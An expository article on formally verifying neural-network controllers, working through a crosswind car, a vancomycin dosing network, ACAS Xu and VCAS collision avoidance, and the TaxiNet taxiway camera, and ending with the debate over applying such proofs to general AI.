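A neural-network verifier proves the upper line without information about roads or weather, and a person proves the lower line in a proof assistant without information about the weights. The lower line covers every function, so retraining the network requires repeating only the proof of ψ(N). The difficult step is finding a ψ that is strong enough to imply Φ, weak enough for a real network to satisfy, and simple enough for a verifier to read.

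### The crosswind car

Daggitt and colleagues apply this to the car described earlier, which must stay on a road six metres wide in a varying crosswind. Boyer, Green and Moore devised the problem for an ordinary control program. In each unit of time, the model does the following:

```
wind     := wind + shift                         shift between −1 and 1
position := position + velocity + wind
reading  := position + error                     error between −0.25 and 0.25
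velocity := velocity + network(reading, previous reading)
```

Position here means the distance from the centre line, so the car is on the road while its position is between −3 and 3. The earlier section gave the condition on the network without explaining it: whenever the current reading p and the previous reading q lie between −3.25 and 3.25, the output y must satisfy −1.25 < y + 2p − q < 1.25. These numbers follow from the goal. The car's last move equals its old velocity plus the wind. Its next move is the same, except that the network adds y and the wind shifts again:

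```
next position = current + (current − previous) + y + shift
              = 2·current − previous + y + shift
              = (y + 2p − q) + shift − 2·(error in p) + (error in q)
```

The last line replaces each true position with the reading minus its error. The bracket has an absolute value below 1.25, the shift is at most 1, and the sensor errors contribute at most 0.5 + 0.25. The total is below 3, so the next position is on the road. Its reading is then within 3.25, so the network's precondition holds again at the next step. By induction, if the car starts in the centre with no sideways motion and no wind, it stays on the road forever. The loop invariant is "the last two positions were on the road", although the network itself contains no loop.

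The assumptions about the world determine how strict ψ is. If the sensor could be wrong by 0.5 metres, the limit would fall from 1.25 to 0.5. With an error of two thirds of a metre, the limit would be zero, and this argument could not prove any controller safe. No network with a constant output satisfies ψ, because two consecutive readings of 3.25 require y below −2 and two of −3.25 require y above 2. But the formula y = q − 2p satisfies ψ exactly, so the example demonstrates the proof method, not a need for a neural network. The theorem covers the car's position only at whole time steps, whereas a real car moves continuously.

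Other tools analyse the network and the physics together, in one calculation that tracks every state the system can reach over time. They need no hand-written ψ, but their guarantees usually cover only a fixed period, which Daggitt and colleagues put at a few hundred time steps at most. In the latest competition for such tools, four entrants attempted 12 benchmarks (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026, *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*).

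### Four proof assistants and a drug dose

Daggitt and colleagues completed the induction in Agda, Rocq, Isabelle/HOL and Imandra. Vehicle exports ψ to each and represents the network as a function whose definition is hidden. ψ is an axiom in Rocq and Imandra, and an explicit assumption of the theorems about the car in Isabelle. Each export needed fewer than 1,000 lines of code in Vehicle. Agda has no standard library of real numbers, so the Agda version uses fractions, which is sound only for networks without functions such as tanh.

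None of the four assistants checks ψ(N) itself. They rely on Marabou's answer and on Vehicle to translate ψ faithfully for both Marabou and the assistant. The Agda and Rocq versions can detect a substituted network by comparing a digital fingerprint of the network file with that of the verified file. The Isabelle and Imandra versions don't yet do this. Daggitt and colleagues expect that certificates like those Desmartin and colleagues check could eventually remove the need to trust the solver. The effects of rounding in the running network, and the claim that the wind never shifts by more than 1, would still need separate evidence.

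Their more demanding example is a device that chooses doses of the antibiotic vancomycin from a patient's current drug concentration, temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. The requirement is that the concentration never exceeds a limit, C_safe. A standard equation gives the concentration at time t after a dose D:

```
C(D, t) = D·a / (V·(a − e)) · (exp(−e·t) − exp(−a·t))
```

Here a is the rate at which the body absorbs the drug, e is the rate at which it eliminates the drug, and V is the volume of blood. The concentration peaks at t = ln(a/e)/(a − e). Daggitt and colleagues assume that doses are at least this far apart, so every earlier dose is already wearing off when the next one arrives. It is then enough to require:

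```
ψ:  concentration now + peak from the new dose alone  ≤  C_safe
```

If the blood already contains 60% of the permitted concentration, the new dose may add at most the remaining 40%. With the sample rates a = 3.5 and e = 4.5, a dose adds at most about 0.32·D/V.

The proof that ψ prevents an overdose takes about 1,200 lines in Rocq and uses Rocq's calculus library to find the peak. Marabou proved ψ for a network with hidden layers of 128 and 64 units. Marabou can't handle the exponentials exactly, so Vehicle gives it rounded bounds, and Rocq proves that the true values lie between them.

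A network that always prescribes a dose of zero satisfies ψ, so the theorem doesn't establish that the patient receives enough of the drug. The theorem also assumes that the body is a single volume of blood with known rates. The intended training data are simulated. Verifying the network for a patient with different rates would require a new Marabou query, though the Rocq proof would still apply.

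### ACAS Xu and its table

Collision avoidance became the field's standard example partly because its networks have an unusually clear target, a table of scores that they are meant to approximate. Large airliners must already carry the TCAS collision avoidance system, and ACAS X is a family of planned successors. The ACAS Xu version, for unmanned aircraft, advises turns. According to Katz and colleagues, engineers computed a score for each possible advisory by solving a decision problem that weighs the risk of collision against unnecessary alerts. The resulting table takes up more than 2 gigabytes, which may be too large for certified aircraft hardware. An experimental set of 45 networks approximates it in less than 3 megabytes.

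There is one network for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network takes as input the distance to the intruder, two angles and two speeds. It scores five options: "clear of conflict", a weak left or right turn (1.5 degrees per second), and a strong left or right turn (3 degrees per second). The system selects the option with the lowest score. Each input is a physical quantity, so an aviation expert can write conditions on the inputs. The expert can also compare a surprising output with the table.

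The rule about head-on encounters mentioned earlier, one of the ten properties that Katz and colleagues tested, reads in full:

```
if    the distance is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet,
      the intruder is within 0.06 radians of straight ahead,
      its heading differs from the aircraft's own by at least 3.10 radians,
      and the speeds are at least 980 (own) and 960 (intruder) feet per second
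then  "clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score
```

Reluplex proved this property for all 42 networks to which it applies. But the two aircraft approach each other at a speed of at least about 1,940 feet per second, so they are less than a second apart. Even a strong turn would change the aircraft's direction by less than three degrees in that time, so no horizontal advice could do much. The proof excludes a gross error by the network, but it doesn't show that the network's advice prevents a collision.

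Another property covers an intruder behind the aircraft and to its right, flying in nearly the same direction, with a large vertical separation. If the previous advice was "weak left", the network should either repeat it or output "clear of conflict". After about 11 hours, Reluplex found an input for which the network gives different advice, contrary to the table. Simulations had already shown such a discrepancy, and Katz and colleagues said retraining would address it.

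A failed proof can also reveal a mistake in the specification. Katz and colleagues expected that "clear of conflict" would never have the worst score when a slow intruder is far away. This was false for 35 of the 36 networks they tested. The behaviour later turned out to be acceptable, because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, even when the intruder is distant.

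### Proofs that the advice prevents collisions

To prove that following the advice avoids collisions, a verifier also needs a model of how aircraft move. Katz and colleagues left this as future work. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) addressed this by calculating a set that contains every state the aircraft could reach and checking whether the set includes a near mid-air collision. Its networks were "notional", not those of an operational system.

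Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, obtained guarantees without a time limit. Differential dynamic logic extends the program logic of the opening section to programs that contain differential equations. The formula [α]Q means that Q is true after every possible run of α, where α can include both a controller's decisions and the continuous motion that follows them. The method has four steps:

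1. An expert describes a control envelope, which states the permitted actions in each situation without choosing among them. The expert proves in the logic that no sequence of permitted actions causes a collision, using an invariant.
2. A tool converts the envelope into a formula that relates each state to the permitted actions.
3. A network verifier looks for a state that satisfies the invariant but in which the network chooses a forbidden action.
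4. If no such state exists, the safety theorem for the envelope also applies to the network.

Here ψ is the statement that the network stays within the envelope whenever the invariant holds. It usually contains nonlinear terms, which ordinary network verifiers can't handle. For example, if a car approaches the one ahead with relative speed v and maximum braking B, a simple invariant requires the gap to exceed the braking distance, v²/(2B). Teuber and colleagues bound such terms above and below with straight lines and pass the resulting linear problems to an existing verifier. If the verifier finds a possible counterexample, their tool checks the exact formula in the surrounding region, where every ReLU has a fixed state, so the network is a linear function.

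Teuber and colleagues applied the method to VCAS, a set of networks with 270 ReLUs each that advise climbing or descending. These aren't the ACAS Xu networks. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes VCAS as an open-source proof of concept inspired by early ACAS X prototypes. For the envelope, Teuber and colleagues used an existing proof about ACAS X by Jeannin and others. The table gives their results for an intruder in level flight.

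| Previous advisory | Result | Regions with counterexamples |
|---|---|---|
| do not climb | safe | none |
| do not descend | safe | none |
| descend, at least 1,500 feet per minute | unsafe | 49,428 |
| climb, at least 1,500 | unsafe | 34,658 |
| strengthen descent to at least 1,500 | unsafe | 5,360 |
| strengthen climb to at least 1,500 | unsafe | 11,323 |
| strengthen descent to at least 2,500 | unsafe | 5,259 |
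| strengthen climb to at least 2,500 | unsafe | 7,846 |

In one counterexample, the network issues a climb advisory and then a descent advisory, and a near mid-air collision follows six seconds later. The envelope permitted an action that would have avoided it. The number of regions depends on how the ReLUs divide the input space, so it doesn't measure danger. It does show that the method lists the unsafe inputs exhaustively, which could help engineers retrain the network or switch to a backup controller.

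The two "safe" results do not cover the advisory "clear of conflict", which the earlier proof by Jeannin and others also left out, and they hold only when the starting state is inside the invariant. When Teuber and colleagues let the intruder climb or descend, they found counterexamples for these two networks as well.

Their proof also combines results from two tools with a pen-and-paper argument. Vehicle can connect the two halves of such a proof inside a proof assistant, but it can't yet use the solver that Teuber and colleagues built for curved specifications.

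### A camera on the taxiway

The networks in the car, the drug device and the collision-avoidance systems all take measured quantities as input. If a network takes photographs instead, W must also describe how a camera turns each situation into an image. Yang and Rinard were able to write such a model for an empty synthetic road, but nobody has one for an airport in all weather conditions.

*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) replaces the camera model with measurements. It studies TaxiNet, a network in an experimental Boeing system that keeps an aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway. The network estimates the aircraft's distance from the line and its angle to the line from a colour image of 360 by 200 pixels. The aircraft must never stray more than 8 metres from the line or turn more than 35 degrees away from it.

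Păsăreanu and colleagues sorted the estimates into five positions and three headings, and counted the network's mistakes on 11,108 labelled images. In 7,035 of these images, the aircraft was pointing straight ahead. The network classified 4,748 of them (67.5%) as straight ahead, 30.4% as turning left and 2.1% as turning right. The researchers then modelled the camera and the network together as a random device with these error rates, and added simple models of the controller and the aircraft. They used the program PRISM to calculate the probability of the aircraft leaving the taxiway within a given number of steps.

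One path to failure starts with the aircraft at the far left of the taxiway, pointing straight ahead. The network misclassifies this position as the centre in 38.2% of images. If it also misclassifies the heading as turned to the right, the controller steers left to correct it, and the aircraft leaves the taxiway. The two errors are independent in the model, so their joint probability is 0.382 × 0.021, or about 0.8% per step.

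The labelled images included only 398 from the far left. The network placed none of them to the right of the centre, so this mistake has a probability of zero in the model. But no errors in 398 trials is compatible with an error rate of up to about 0.75%, at 95% confidence. This mistake would also usually make the controller steer off the taxiway, so leaving it out could noticeably lower the estimated risk. Păsăreanu and colleagues calculated confidence intervals for the whole system, but these also ignore mistakes that never occurred in the data, and the calculation could not go beyond four steps within two hours. They suggest that formal proofs could show such mistakes are impossible.

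The researchers also tested a guard that inspects the network's internal values and takes another picture if they match a pattern associated with errors. The guard accepted 82.1% of the images. The network's accuracy for headings was 76% on the accepted images, compared with 70% on all images. Adding the guard also reduced the calculated risk of leaving the taxiway.

All these figures assume that future images come from the same source as the test images. This matters because TaxiNet's accuracy varies with lighting. In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) found that it estimated the heading correctly in 91.25% of bright images and 53.87% of dark ones. They then calculated the highest probability of leaving the taxiway over two periods of 20 steps, assuming at least a 90% probability that the aircraft starts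 centred and straight.

| Lighting | Probability of failure |
|---|---|
| bright, then bright | 0.030 |
| bright, then dark | 0.323 |
| dark, then bright | 0.368 |
| dark, then dark | 0.551 |
| mixed at random at every step | 0.307 |

The figure from pooling all the images is ten times too high for a bright day and much too low for a dark one. Splitting the data by condition corrects this error, but only for conditions that somebody has identified and photographed.

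Watson and colleagues can also work backwards from any acceptable risk to calculate the weakest precondition on the aircraft's starting position, much as Dijkstra did for programs. For longer journeys they use a rule resembling a loop invariant. If each period keeps the invariant true and fails with probability at most r, the probability of failure over k periods is at most 1 − (1 − r)^k. With r = 1% and 100 periods, this bound is 63%. The guarantee for the crosswind car doesn't weaken with time, because its network property has no exceptions.

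*Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) allows TaxiNet's estimates to be arbitrarily wrong, instead of using error rates, and works out what the network must get right for the aircraft to stay safe. This produces a ψ without a dataset. But ψ refers to the aircraft's true position, so proving it for images requires the missing camera model. Watson and colleagues point out that this kind of approach also gives no measure of risk if the network fails to meet its obligations.

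### Use in certification

Katz and colleagues report that earlier certification work on ACAS Xu included 1.5 million simulated encounters, but argue that these simulations can't rule out errors between the tested points. Even so, the published proofs mostly concern prototypes. In 2026, *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* still used VCAS and its horizontal counterpart as test cases for certification.

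Industry has also chosen less critical applications for verification. Collins Aerospace supplied the aircraft-wear benchmark in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The benchmark's three convolutional networks estimate the remaining useful life of a component, which helps engineers schedule maintenance. Collins and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) used a network of this kind in a joint report, *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance (ForMuLA)* (2023). The properties they examined include stability under small changes in the sensor readings and monotonicity, meaning that signs of greater wear don't lengthen the predicted life. Proving these two properties wouldn't establish that the predictions are accurate.

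EASA published its first guidance on machine learning in 2021, for systems that assist people, and extended it in 2024 to systems that share tasks with them. A separate industry standard, ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, covers how companies develop and certify machine-learning systems. Păsăreanu and colleagues suggest that failure probabilities like those for TaxiNet could fill a gap in the quantitative evidence for certification.

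### The dispute over general AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, including Seshia, 2024) proposes applying the same scheme to much more capable AI. Developers would combine a mathematical model of the world, a specification of acceptable effects on it, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof. These correspond to W, Φ and the provers in the crosswind example. The guarantee holds relative to the world model, and it can limit the probability of harm instead of ruling harm out.

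Dickson (2024) objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs are about symbols, not the physical world. He argues that the most serious threats from AI involve systems too complex to model, such as human biology, and that nobody could measure their starting conditions precisely enough.

This objection is a stronger form of Smith's argument about models, and the taxiway case supports it. A camera's view of an airport was already too complex to describe, and the measurements that replaced the description gave misleading results when the light changed. But a world model doesn't have to be exact. The proof for the crosswind car works without predicting the wind, as long as the wind's changes stay within a limit, although a sensor error of two thirds of a metre was already too much. The dispute therefore depends on whether anyone can set limits wide enough to include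 what an advanced AI might really do and encounter, yet narrow enough for a useful system to pass.
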